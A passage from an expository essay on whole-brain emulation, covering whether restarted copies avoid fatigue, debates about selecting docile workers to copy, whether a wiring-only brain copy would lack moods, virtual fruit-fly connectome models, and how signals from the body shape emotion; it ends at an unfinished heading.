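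Performance may not fall at a constant rate either. During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked military volunteers to watch a large clock for up to two hours and report when the hand jumped twice its usual distance. According to an article in Discover, their performance dropped steeply in the first half-hour and then declined more gradually. If other work followed this pattern, a copy that ran for an hour would spend most of that time below its best, and employers would do better to restart copies more often. But few jobs are as monotonous as watching a clock. The arithmetic also assumes that an emulation tires as its original did, and whether it would depends on what causes fatigue.

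Even so, the argument doesn't depend on exact rates. As long as a rested copy works better than a tired one, an employer can keep replacing tired copies with rested ones. The workforce's output could then stay steady even though every worker in it gets tired, so steady output wouldn't be evidence that emulation had removed fatigue.

### What restarted copies lose

The copy that starts at ten o'clock does not know what the nine o'clock copy learned. Hanson acknowledges that spurs give up the chance to learn from their tasks. In a comment on the economics site Econlib, he notes that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers.

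Copies could leave notes for their successors, but reading notes takes time. On Hanson's figures, a handover of more than about five and a half minutes an hour would cancel the advantage of restarting copies over running a single emulation that takes breaks. If that single emulation also spends half the day on sleep and leisure, restarting remains more efficient until the handover takes just over half of each hour.

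Restarting is therefore best suited to work that leaves little to remember. Alexander's example is a surgeon who performs five operations a day and carries nothing over from one day to the next. The employer lets the emulation sleep for one full night and then saves it. When a copy starts to tire, it finishes its current operation, and a rested copy does the next. Patients never get a tired surgeon, and the employer pays for only one night's sleep. However, no copy can learn from a complication, so after ten years the surgeon would be no more skilled than on the first day. For the surgeon to improve, at least one copy would have to keep running, and that copy would need to sleep.

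An employer could use the same method to spread the benefit of a holiday. Suppose that an emulation has two weeks off, and the employer saves it on the morning it returns and starts every working day from that saved state. Over a thousand working days, the holiday averages about 20 minutes of running time per day. Each copy feels as if it has just got back, then tires during the day as anyone would. But each copy is a little more out of date than the one before. On the thousandth day, the emulation would need to catch up on almost three years of news, software updates and changes of staff. At some point it would be more efficient to let one copy learn all this, send it on holiday and save it again.

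Alexander also describes a version in which one emulation, the "trunk", has every day off. Each morning it splits into a thousand copies, which work for 24 hours and are then gone. At any moment 99.9 per cent of the emulations are working, and the trunk can keep up with the news, though not with the work. But Hanson's rate of 0.1 per cent of performance lost per minute cannot hold for 24 hours, because a copy that never paused would lose 144 per cent. These copies would need breaks, and by the end they would be short of sleep.

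All these schemes need copies that are willing to work until they end. Someone who regarded the end of a copy as death might refuse, or spend the hour looking for a way out. Hanson compares the situation to being at a party after taking a drug that will prevent any memory of the evening. The guest could think "I'm about to die", or just that they won't remember the evening. Hanson predicts that emulations will take the second attitude, because a competitive economy would select for it. A faithful copy of someone who took the first attitude would make a bad spur, so the schemes depend on choosing the right person to copy.

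### Choosing whom to copy

An employer who can copy one worker a million times can be selective. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the few hundred most productive people among billions, which would make the typical emulation about as exceptional as a Nobel laureate or an Olympic gold medallist. He expects emulations to be conscientious, emotionally stable early risers, as productive people today tend to be. They would also tend to be workaholics, working perhaps 12 hours a day as they experience it.

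Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks selection would go much further. In a critique of the book on Econlib, he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. If they did, Hanson could not use typical human behaviour to predict how emulations would behave. In a shorter assessment on Econlib, Caplan concludes that emulations would differ only modestly from other kinds of AI, and that it is silly to discuss their love lives. *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Caplan's estimate that at least 90 per cent of the book's details are wrong if employers copy robot-like people and treat them as slaves.

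Caplan's reason, given in *Robin's Turing Test* on his newsletter Bet On It, is that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. He also thinks that copying would make threats more effective. A slave owner who doesn't know how much each worker can produce will set some quotas too high and punish people who could never have met them. In another post, on Econlib (2016), Caplan points out that an owner with many copies of the same person would have much better information about what each could produce.

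Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. He thinks emulations may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today but would still be recognisably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week from about 1820 to 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. Hanson wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that, after reading about the economics of slavery, he still could not find a rationale for emulations so docile that they lacked human-like personalities.

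Caplan is probably right that many employers would prefer docile workers, at least for routine jobs. But they could only choose among copies of people who exist. Even the most docile workaholic sleeps, loses concentration and makes slips, and a faithful copy would too. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulations inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" of evolution, including desires that no longer serve a purpose. Selection could make a workforce more patient than average, but it could not produce a worker with unlimited patience.

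Alexander mainly worries that competition would eventually leave emulations with no leisure, chiefly because employers would alter the brain model. He also questions Hanson's habit of assuming that a more competitive future will adopt more efficient arrangements. He compares this with engineer John Watkins's 1900 forecast that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Restarting an emulated surgeon after every few operations may be efficient, but a society might still forbid it.

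In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people who think only about the task in front of them are often not the most productive. He says that breaks improve productivity, that this effect doesn't seem to depend much on motivation, and that a wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities outside the current task. If he is right about mind-wandering, hourly restarts have another drawback, because a copy that notices a better way of doing the job may have no time to follow it up, and its successor will not remember the idea.

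### Consistent work and accurate work

Restarting from a saved state would remove much of the day-to-day variation in an emulation's work, because no copy would start after a bad night or an argument at home. The copies could still make mistakes. A well-rested bookkeeper can misread a figure, and if the original bookkeeper misunderstood a tax rule, every copy would start with the same misunderstanding.

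Today's AI systems also show that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A language model normally starts each new conversation from the same stored network, so it does not tire over a day of serving customers. Yet leading models sometimes guess when they lack the answer, and some guess far more often than others. All of them run on computers, so the differences must come from how their developers built, trained and configured them. An emulation's tendency to guess would come, at least at first, from the person it was copied from.

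## The view that a copy of the wiring would lose mood and motivation

In *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022), a paper in the Journal of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that a copy of a brain's wiring might lack moods and desires, and perhaps even beliefs. Mandelbaum, to whom Hanson replied, doubts that an emulation would do anything once switched on. People who expect faithful copies and people who expect tireless workers agree that it would.

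### From missing chemicals to missing beliefs

Mandelbaum treats the connectome as the natural thing for builders to copy, then lists what it omits. A wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline and histamine. It also leaves out neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids that neurons release as signals, and the hormones that reach the brain from the rest of the body.

Some of his evidence that these chemicals matter comes from medicine. Many antidepressants act on serotonin rather than on the connections between neurons. He also quotes two supporters of connectomics, Joshua Morgan and Jeff Lichtman, who wrote that drugs can rapidly bring on sleep, calm, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. If a person can go from calm to agitated while the connectome stays the same, the connectome alone cannot determine which of those states a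 model would be in.

Mandelbaum then says that a connectome would also leave out lasting traits that people see in themselves, such as being energetic or patient. This claim is weaker than his claim about passing states. The drug evidence shows that a person's state can change while the wiring stays the same, but it doesn't show that the difference between a patient person and an impatient one lies outside the wiring. The connectome includes the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin and the neurons that control them. Some of a person's temperament may well depend on how these neurons are connected, although a map of the connections would not show where the chemicals act or how strongly.

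A copy without feelings might also have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Builders who copied a brain without understanding it could not program goals into it either, and an emulation with neither goals nor desires would not do anything on its own. It might also lack beliefs, since many theories define a belief partly by how it combines with desires to cause action. A man who believes there is milk in the fridge will go and get it only if he wants milk. Some theorists add that a state is not a belief unless contrary evidence hurts. Mandelbaum concludes that emulations without beliefs and desires would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control.

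This argument combines two claims that need different support. The first is that brain chemistry changes what people do and that a wiring diagram leaves it out. Neuroscientists can test this. The second is that desire requires conscious feeling, which a computer model might lack even if it included all of the brain's chemistry.

### Biology or finer functions

Mandelbaum thinks the importance of brain chemistry leaves defenders of emulation with two options. One is the biological theory of consciousness, which he associates with the philosopher Ned Block. On this theory, conscious experience depends on the specific machinery of neurons, including the way they convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. If so, an emulation on an ordinary computer would have no experiences.

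The alternative is to remain a functionalist. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so anything that does the same job has the same state. But if chemistry makes a psychological difference, some of the functions that matter must lie below the level of the neuron. Mandelbaum calls this position subneural functionalism. It allows for emulation but makes it less attractive, because builders would need more data and knowledge to copy the brain in finer detail. If they had to copy it molecule for molecule, he thinks the project would be unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

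He claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory, not that it is true. His discussion of the alternative moves too quickly from neurons to molecules. A model can represent dopamine by its concentration in each small region without tracking individual molecules, as Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6 does. By their estimates, tracking every molecule would take 10¹⁸ times as much computing power as level 6. The effects of drugs depend on the dose, which is some reason to think that concentrations are what matter for mood.

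### How one circuit produces different activity

An ordinary neurotransmitter acts quickly and briefly on receptors close to where a neuron releases it. *Neuroendocrine modulation sustains the C. elegans forward motor state* explains that neuromodulators can spread much further and have longer-lasting effects.

For what they do to circuits, Mandelbaum relies on the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who are known for their work on small nervous systems. One of these is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that moves the animal's stomach. It produces a fast rhythm for filtering food and a slower one, which is active only some of the time, for chewing. Some neurons can join either rhythm, and neuromodulators influence which one they join. According to *Dopamine*, a review of that chemical's role in movement, dopamine alters every aspect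 of the fast circuit, including the currents through the neurons' membranes and the strength of their synapses. Neuromodulators can affect every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. (Mandelbaum attributes this finding to the worm *C. elegans*, but it comes from the crab.)

A simulation from Marder's laboratory shows that a small change can alter a circuit's behavior. Of the circuit's five neurons, two inhibit each other and fire in a fast rhythm, two others inhibit each other and fire in a slow rhythm, and the fifth, the hub, is connected to both pairs. The hub fires with the slow pair at first, but it switches to the fast pair if the researchers weaken the electrical connections between the neurons, the chemical synapses onto the hub, or the inhibition within each pair. The wiring diagram stays the same, so nobody could tell from it which rhythm the hub would follow.

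Neuromodulators also reconfigure circuits in larger nervous systems. *Beyond the connectome* (2012), a review by Bargmann, describes examples in worms, fruit flies and the vertebrate retina. In the retina, dopamine released around dawn helps switch the circuits from night vision to day vision.

These cases suggest that the listless copy Mandelbaum imagines is only one possible result of copying the wiring. Every circuit has synaptic strengths and membrane properties, so builders who ignored neuromodulators would still have to choose values for these, and would freeze the brain in one chemical state. If they fitted the values to recordings from a cheerful morning, the emulation might stay in something like that morning's mood permanently. If they took the values from many different experiments, the result might be a state that no living brain is ever in.

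### How many chemicals there are

Sandberg and Bostrom had already discussed this problem in 2008. They counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and cited a 2006 list of 272 signalling substances with known receptors.

In 2003, researchers were still discovering transmitters. The human genome encodes about 800 receptors in the largest receptor family, and roughly half of them serve the senses. Of the rest, 150 to 200 still had no known chemical partner. Researchers were identifying partners for seven or eight a year. At that rate, they would finish in about twenty years and discover some 50 more transmitters.

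In their roadmap for whole-brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom write that modelling all the interactions between neuromodulators and neurons is "probably crucial", because neuromodulation affects mood, consciousness, learning and perception. Besides a list of these substances, builders would need to know how much each one changes each kind of neuron, which Sandberg and Bostrom call a sizeable challenge.

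A simple brain can have complex chemistry. OpenWorm's *Bentley 2016*, a summary of research on *C. elegans*, reports more than 250 known or predicted neuropeptides in an animal with about 300 neurons.

### The Eon Systems fly

When Eon Systems presented its virtual fruit fly in March 2026, its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The fly's brain model consists almost entirely of wiring, so it is a useful test of what wiring can reproduce without chemistry.

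Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the virtual fly works. Its brain is the model from Philip Shiu's group, with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, stimulates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body (a real fly has more than 1,000). Some of those it reads set the forward speed, and others control steering, grooming or feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

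The leg controllers belong to the body model and had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon Systems compares the command neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and the virtual fly has none of these neurons.

Eon Systems acknowledges that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing" from its virtual fly. It notes that a real fly's response to a stimulus depends on hunger, fullness, arousal, mating, egg-laying, recent experience and neuromodulators. A fly that has just eaten may ignore sugar that a hungry fly would eat, but the virtual fly cannot become full. The company also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can produce everything a fly does.

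The equation for a single neuron shows why a model of this kind has no moods. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, use the same type of neuron as Shiu's group and give its equation:

τ × dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, g is the input from other neurons, and τ is 20 milliseconds. The neuron fires when v rises above −45 millivolts, so a steady input has to exceed 7 millivolts to make it fire. Once the input stops, v returns towards rest, and after a tenth of a second less than 1 per cent of the effect remains. The model could represent hunger as a slow change in v₀. If hunger raised the resting voltage of feeding neurons by 2 millivolts, an input of just over 5 millivolts would make them fire. But v₀ is fixed, so the model can stay in a particular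 state for minutes only if activity keeps circulating through loops of neurons.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which objected that the body model produced most of the behaviour, also criticised the virtual environment. The environment may be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so nobody can tell whether the brain model is making decisions. The foundation would check whether the digital fly moves from one internal state to another as a real fly does. It would also compare the two flies' neural activity when they aren't performing a task, which seems a good time to look for anything like a mood.

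Other researchers built a virtual animal to show how misleading such demonstrations can be. Minnick and colleagues mention that it combined a worm's connectome with a fly's body, and that a trained program translated the worm's neural activity into leg movements. The virtual animal walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so its ability to walk must have come from the trained program.

### A fly model that can learn but not get thirsty

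Minnick and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a model they described in October 2026. It has 172,433 neurons and covers both the brain and the nerve cord of one female fly. The researchers trained nothing and used two fixed rules to connect the network to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of virtual arenas. When they shuffled the network's connections but kept the number each neuron had, it reached only 18 per cent.

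Whether the fly turned towards an odour depended on valence, the researchers' term for the balance between neurons that drive approach and neurons that drive avoidance. These are output neurons of the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain involved in learning about smells. The real wiring gave a valence of 1.41 and the shuffled wiring 0.11. When the researchers fixed the valence at zero, the fly walked normally but reached no odour source. It behaved rather like Mandelbaum's emulation without desires, but only because the researchers had overridden a signal that the wiring normally supplied.

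This is some evidence against the idea that a copy of the wiring would have no drive at all. It is limited because one of the researchers' own rules turned the valence into steering, and the fly had no hunger that could change its interest in a smell.

The researchers also added a form of learning that depends on dopamine. Pairing an odour with a punishment signal weakened the synapses that led to approach. All 20 flies reached the odour before training, but none did after six training episodes. The researchers supplied the dopamine signal themselves rather than having the network's own dopamine neurons produce it.

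At first the simulated flies also learned incorrectly, coming to avoid the odour even if the punishment had arrived without it. About two thirds of the cells that represent odours fired whether or not there was a smell, whereas in a real fly 5 to 10 per cent of them respond to a given odour. To make the flies learn properly, Minnick and colleagues had to reduce the strength of one class of synapses to 15 per cent of the value they had derived from the wiring.

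A thirsty fly extends its proboscis, the tube it drinks through, when it tastes water. Water activates the neuron that extends the proboscis in the model from Shiu's group, but not in Minnick and colleagues' model. Neither model can become thirsty, so neither can switch between the two responses. In real flies, neurons that detect a hunger hormone and the concentration of the blood adjust how much sugar and water the fly takes in, acting through cells that release or receive peptides. A model would need at least some of that chemistry for its response to water to change with thirst.

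### Why emulation need not stop at the wiring

These results support Mandelbaum's objection to copying only the wiring, but few supporters of emulation plan to do that. Sandberg and Bostrom devote several pages of their roadmap to neuromodulators and how these chemicals spread between cells. If mood depends on dopamine, an emulation has to model dopamine. The objection helps establish how detailed an emulation must be, but it does not show that a detailed one would lack moods.

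The reply works well for what moods do, as distinct from how they feel, and Mandelbaum's own assumptions support it. For the sake of argument, he grants that mental events are physical events and that a computer could in principle compute everything neurons do. That includes the neural activity that gets a person out of bed, so a sufficiently detailed emulation would get up too, rather than do nothing. A supporter of the biological theory could still deny that the emulation wanted to get up, if wanting requires feeling.

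### What the extra detail costs

If subneural functionalism is true, emulation may still be possible, but it would be more expensive. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 what it would take to store a model of a human brain and run it at normal speed. The last column gives their more optimistic forecast of when a million dollars would buy enough processing power.

| Level of detail | Storage (terabytes) | Calculations per second | Forecast year |
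|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neural network | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 |
| 6: metabolome | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| 10: single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Level 6 needs 125 times as much storage and ten million times as much processing as level 4. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulation on the scale of the human brain that ran on the LineShine supercomputer at about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Level 6 would need about 400 million times that rate. The simulation used simple spiking neurons and estimated their connections from brain imaging. It left out changes in synaptic strength because there was too little evidence to set them reliably across a whole brain.

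The estimate for level 6 is probably much higher than mood requires. It assumes that a computer tracks 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ tiny compartments and updates them 10,000 times a second, but neuromodulators typically change what neurons do over seconds or minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single synapse was detectable up to 20 micrometres away. If builders divided a 1.2-litre brain into cubes of that width, they would have about 150 billion cubes, and tracking 200 neuromodulators in each would take 30 trillion numbers instead of 10¹⁸. Some regions would need a finer grid, and the builders would still have to model the effects on each neuron, which takes roughly the detail of level 5. Even so, tracking the chemicals might add little computation.

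The data will probably be harder to get. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neuromodulators are even harder to record on a large scale than the electrical activity of neurons. Expansion microscopy is a promising way to detect the molecules that electron microscopy misses. Technicians make the tissue swell until a light microscope can show its synapses, while molecular labels stay in place. But a preserved brain can show its chemistry only as it was around the time of death. To reproduce moods, builders would need to know what makes each chemical rise and fall.

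Builders would also have to fit the model to one person. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, says this is already difficult for spiking models of a whole hemisphere, because they are so large and rest on so many assumptions. Adding hundreds of chemicals would make fitting harder.

Research on worms offers a partial solution. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines the worm's anatomy with data on which genes are active in each cell and tests of which peptides bind to which receptors. The result is a draft map of the "wireless" signalling between neurons, made without observing the peptides as they travelled. However, the map describes the species, not an individual worm. A person's temperament may depend on how many receptors of each kind that person has, and where. If builders combined one man's wiring with a chemical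 map of the average human brain, the emulation might have his memories but not his temperament.

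## Emotion and mood without a biological body

A brain model that included every neuromodulator would still have no heart, gut or adrenal glands. In a living person these organs respond to emotion and send signals that affect it, so an emulation needs a body model to replace them. How accurate the body model must be depends on what the body contributes to an emotion, which psychologists have disputed since the 1880s. It also depends on whether the aim is to reproduce emotions or moods. An emotion is a short reaction to something, such as fear of an approaching dog, while a mood is a background state that lasts for hours or longer.

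### The path of a fright

Suppose a woman steps into the road and sees a car coming towards her. The table lists each step of her fright, in brain and body, and the part of an emulation that would have to reproduce it.

| Step | What happens in the woman | Part of the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Her eyes send signals to her brain, which recognises the car | Environment and body models for the light and the eyes, brain model for the recognition |
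| Alarm | The amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, responds to the threat and activates the hypothalamus and brainstem | Brain model |
| Hormones | Her adrenal glands release adrenaline within seconds and cortisol over the following minutes | Body model |
| Organs | Her heart and breathing speed up and her gut slows down | Body model |
| Return signals | Nerves carry signals from the organs, and blood brings hormones and dissolved gases to the brain | Body model |
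| Response to the return signals | The brainstem and the insula, a region of cortex, register the state of the body | Brain model |

*Abnormal cardiovascular sympathetic and parasympathetic responses to physical and emotional stimuli*, a study of people who feel detached from themselves, describes the outgoing half of this loop, in which the amygdala and parts of the cortex drive the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Heart-brain axis pathophysiological understanding and clinical impact* describes the returning half, in which the insula combines signals from nerves, hormones and the immune system into a subjective emotional state.

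To reproduce the effect of a racing heart on the brain, a simulated body only has to supply the nerve signals and blood chemistry that the heart would have caused. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body's chemistry involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which take at least a second to change. Tracking 2,500 compounds in a thousand parts of the body and updating them every second would take 2.5 million updates a second, compared with about 10²² for their level 6 brain model. Including protein interactions would make the body model more complicated, since by one estimate there are about 650,000 between human proteins.

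Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that simulating the body is unlikely to be a major bottleneck. They base this mostly on models of bones, muscles and movement, and give hormones and nutrients only a few sentences. Simulating these compounds would take little computing power, but builders would also have to know how each one responds to the brain and to the other compounds.

Some parts of the loop could easily be left out of both models. The pituitary gland, which relays the hypothalamus's signal for cortisol to the adrenal glands, usually stays in the skull when a pathologist removes a brain. The spinal cord is also outside the brain, but modelling it would add little work because it has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain.

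### What theories of emotion predict

The psychologist William James argued in 1884 that the body reacts first, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur is the emotion" (quoted in *Understanding Emotions*). On his account, a woman who jumps out of the way of a car is afraid because she feels her heart pounding, and an emulation whose body model sent no signals might still jump but would feel no fear. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects that this does not explain why a car makes the heart pound and a parked bicycle does not, which he considers the most important question. Something in the brain must already have judged the car dangerous.

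The physiologist Walter Cannon, James's best-known critic, found that cats still behaved emotionally after he removed their sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Theories in this tradition place emotion mainly in brain circuits. If they are right, an emulation with accurate circuits would have nearly normal emotions even if its body model were poor.

According to the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, people learn to associate options with bodily reactions, such as a sinking feeling at the thought of a bad investment, and these reactions steer their choices. An emulation without these reactions might reason well but choose badly. However, Damasio also proposes an "as-if" loop, in which the brain imitates the signals the body would send. That loop is within the brain, so an emulation should have it too.

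In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body and interprets it using learned concepts such as anger. Signals from the body correct the predictions. In *Pure Autonomic Failure*, an endnote to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett suggests that patients who get no such signals have feelings based mainly on uncorrected predictions. An emulation whose body model sent no signals would presumably have feelings of the same kind, and might feel fairly normal. A body model that sent the wrong signals could be worse, because the brain model would adjust its predictions to fit them.

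### Emotion after spinal injury and nerve failure

People who have lost some of the signals from their bodies provide the most direct test of these predictions. For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 men who had injured their spinal cords 2 to 17 years earlier. Hohmann, a psychologist and himself a paraplegic, asked them to compare their emotions before and after the injury. Eighteen reported less fear, 20 less anger and 24 less sexual excitement, but 23 said they had become more sentimental and cried or choked up more easily. The losses tended to be greater in men with injuries higher up the cord, which cut off signals from more of the body.

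One man with a neck injury dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he could hardly reach it. He knew he could have burned to death, but he did not feel afraid. Another man still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him. He called what he felt "a mental kind of anger". If these reports are accurate, a person can act angry while feeling much less anger, and an emulation might do the same.

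Hohmann expected to find a loss before he began, and the men had to remember feelings from many years earlier. Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings* (1991). They studied 37 patients, all within about nine years of injury, and trained the interviewers to treat the competing theories as equally valid. Their questionnaires scored the mental side of an emotion, such as a sense of having no control, separately from bodily sensations such as shaking hands.

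Twenty-three of the patients could recall comparable frights from before and after their injury. Their average score for mental fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1. Their average for bodily fear stayed at 7.6, although patients with higher injuries tended to lose more of it. Among the 32 who could recall comparable episodes of anger, the average mental score rose from 14.8 to 16.7, which could be due to chance. All the patients also rated how their emotions had changed, and the averages on 18 of 20 scales pointed to more emotion.

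Bermond and colleagues' design is better than Hohmann's, and their results make a large general loss of emotion unlikely. Neither study can separate the effect of the missing signals from the injury's other effects. For example, three men in Hohmann's study became more fearful, and all three talked about falling. Spinal injury also leaves some of the loop between body and brain intact, because the vagus nerve runs from the organs to the brainstem without passing through the cord, and hormones still arrive in the blood. An emulation with no body model would lose much more of that loop than people with spinal injuries do.

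A brain-scanning experiment shows that people can learn about a threat without the usual bodily reaction. In *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2006) showed angry faces to seven patients with spinal cord injuries and seven healthy people. A painful shock to the arm followed one of the faces half the time. The patients could identify that face, but when no shock came, their heart rate and blood vessels as a group did not respond differently to it than to the other faces. Compared with the healthy group, the patients had more activity in some brain regions and less in others. The threat might therefore have felt different to them, but the experiment was too small to provide much evidence of this.

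Other research suggests that the loss mainly affects how people judge their own feelings. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses a study in which people with complete spinal injuries had trouble judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes, but recognised emotions in other people's faces as well as uninjured people did.

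In pure autonomic failure, a rare disease that begins in middle age, patients lose the nerves that regulate the heart and other organs. Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*, gave such patients the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose cards from several decks and must gradually learn that the decks with the biggest wins lose money overall. Supporters of the somatic marker hypothesis have used the task as evidence that bodily reactions guide good choices. The patients did as well as healthy people on the task and performed normally on tests of social understanding, but scored worse on a test of attributing emotions.

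This is evidence against the strongest version of Damasio's theory, in which good decisions need continuous signals from the body. Heims and colleagues suggest that the patients could rely on habits formed before the disease and on as-if loops. An emulation of an adult, unlike one of an infant, would have the same advantage, since it would begin with decades of learning from a working body.

The body may matter more for how long an emotion lasts. Several of Hohmann's men said they still got frightened but recovered sooner. One used to need two or three hours to calm down after a near miss in his car, but now his fear ended as soon as he knew he was safe. In Bermond and colleagues' study, the duration of fear was one of only two scales on which the average fell, though the fall was too small to be reliable. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear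 evoked freezing independently of initiation* supports the idea in mice. It reports that the rhythm of breathing helps a frightened mouse stay frozen but does not make it freeze. An emulation with a poor body model might startle as quickly as the original person but recover too soon.

### Panic without an amygdala

A rare genetic disease destroyed both amygdalae of a woman researchers call S.M. She is unmoved by snakes, horror films and even real knife attacks. *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (The Psychologist, 2013) reports that Justin Feinstein and his colleagues at the University of Iowa had her inhale carbon dioxide. Within seconds she was groping for the mask and crying for help, and she later described the panic as the worst feeling she had ever had.

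Identical twins with the same kind of damage also panicked. This meant that all three patients had panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. The patients panicked again when the researchers repeated the procedure, but they showed no anxiety while watching the equipment being prepared. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that the result surprised the researchers because earlier work in mice had shown that the amygdala itself can detect carbon dioxide and produce fear.

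Feinstein's team thinks the sight of a snake frightens people through the amygdala, whereas carbon dioxide acts on internal sensors connected to the brainstem and other areas. Healthy people respond to the gas too. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* (2007), Griez, Colasanti and colleagues gave 64 volunteers air containing 0, 9, 17.5 or 35 per cent carbon dioxide, and their feelings were more panic-like at higher concentrations.

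An emulation would need simulated carbon dioxide in its blood, and working sensors for it, to feel the panic that rising carbon dioxide causes. If builders left these out, the emulation could still fear external threats such as cars. If they included them, a fault in the simulated lungs could terrify the emulation when it was in no danger.

In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) later injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug that resembles adrenaline and acts mainly outside the brain. It made both of them anxious. One had a full panic attack, with a pounding heart and severe breathlessness. The other noticed her heart but did not feel breathless or panic. Four of 15 healthy women also panicked. Two patients are too few to establish that breathlessness explains why only one twin panicked, but the experiment shows that changes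 in the body can cause fear in a brain without an amygdala.

### Signals from the heart and gut

Unlike the human experiments, a mouse study by Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, changed the heartbeat alone. The researchers made the heart muscle sensitive to light and fitted each mouse with a small vest whose lamp could set the heart rate. They drove the heart at 900 beats a minute in half-second bursts.

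The mice did not seem to mind the racing heart itself, since they spent as much time on the side of a box where it happened as on the other. But they avoided the exposed arms of a raised maze. They pressed a lever for water as often as other mice while it was safe, but much less once one press in ten could give a shock, and three of the eight did not finish the session. Pacing the heart at a normal 660 beats a minute did not affect anxiety, and fast pacing had less effect when the researchers suppressed activity in the insula.

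A racing heart therefore made the mice more cautious where they already had some reason for caution. This fits Barrett's theory better than the simplest reading of James's, because the same bodily signal had different effects in different settings. It also suggests that an emulation whose simulated heart never sped up might talk sensibly about danger but take more risks than the person it was copied from, a fault that would be overlooked in a short conversation.

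Signals from the gut have less predictable effects. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* (Otsuki, Ichiki and Terunuma, 2026) reviews rodent experiments in which activating nerve cells from the stomach and upper intestine increased anxious behaviour. Cutting the vagus nerve below the diaphragm reduced anxious behaviour, but cutting it in the neck, where it also carries signals to and from other organs, increased it. The cut below the diaphragm also made animals work less for a reward. Otsuki and colleagues warn that direct causal evidence is still limited, and that an animal in pain or short of energy can look anxious. *Paraventricular thalamic neurons respond to vagus nerve activation and modulate anxious behavior* (Xie, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the vagus nerve's influence in mice to a part of the thalamus.

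A faithful emulation may also need a body model fitted to the individual. *Interpreting Anxiety Disorders From the Perspective of Interoceptive Computational Models* reports that a low dose of an adrenaline-like drug raised heart rate and anxiety more in women with generalised anxiety disorder than in healthy women. If part of that difference lies in the heart or its nerves, an anxious woman's emulation could be calmer than she was just because its simulated body was average. The face probably needs less careful modelling, since *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* notes that people born with facial paralysis from Möbius syndrome have normal emotions.

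### Why mood is harder

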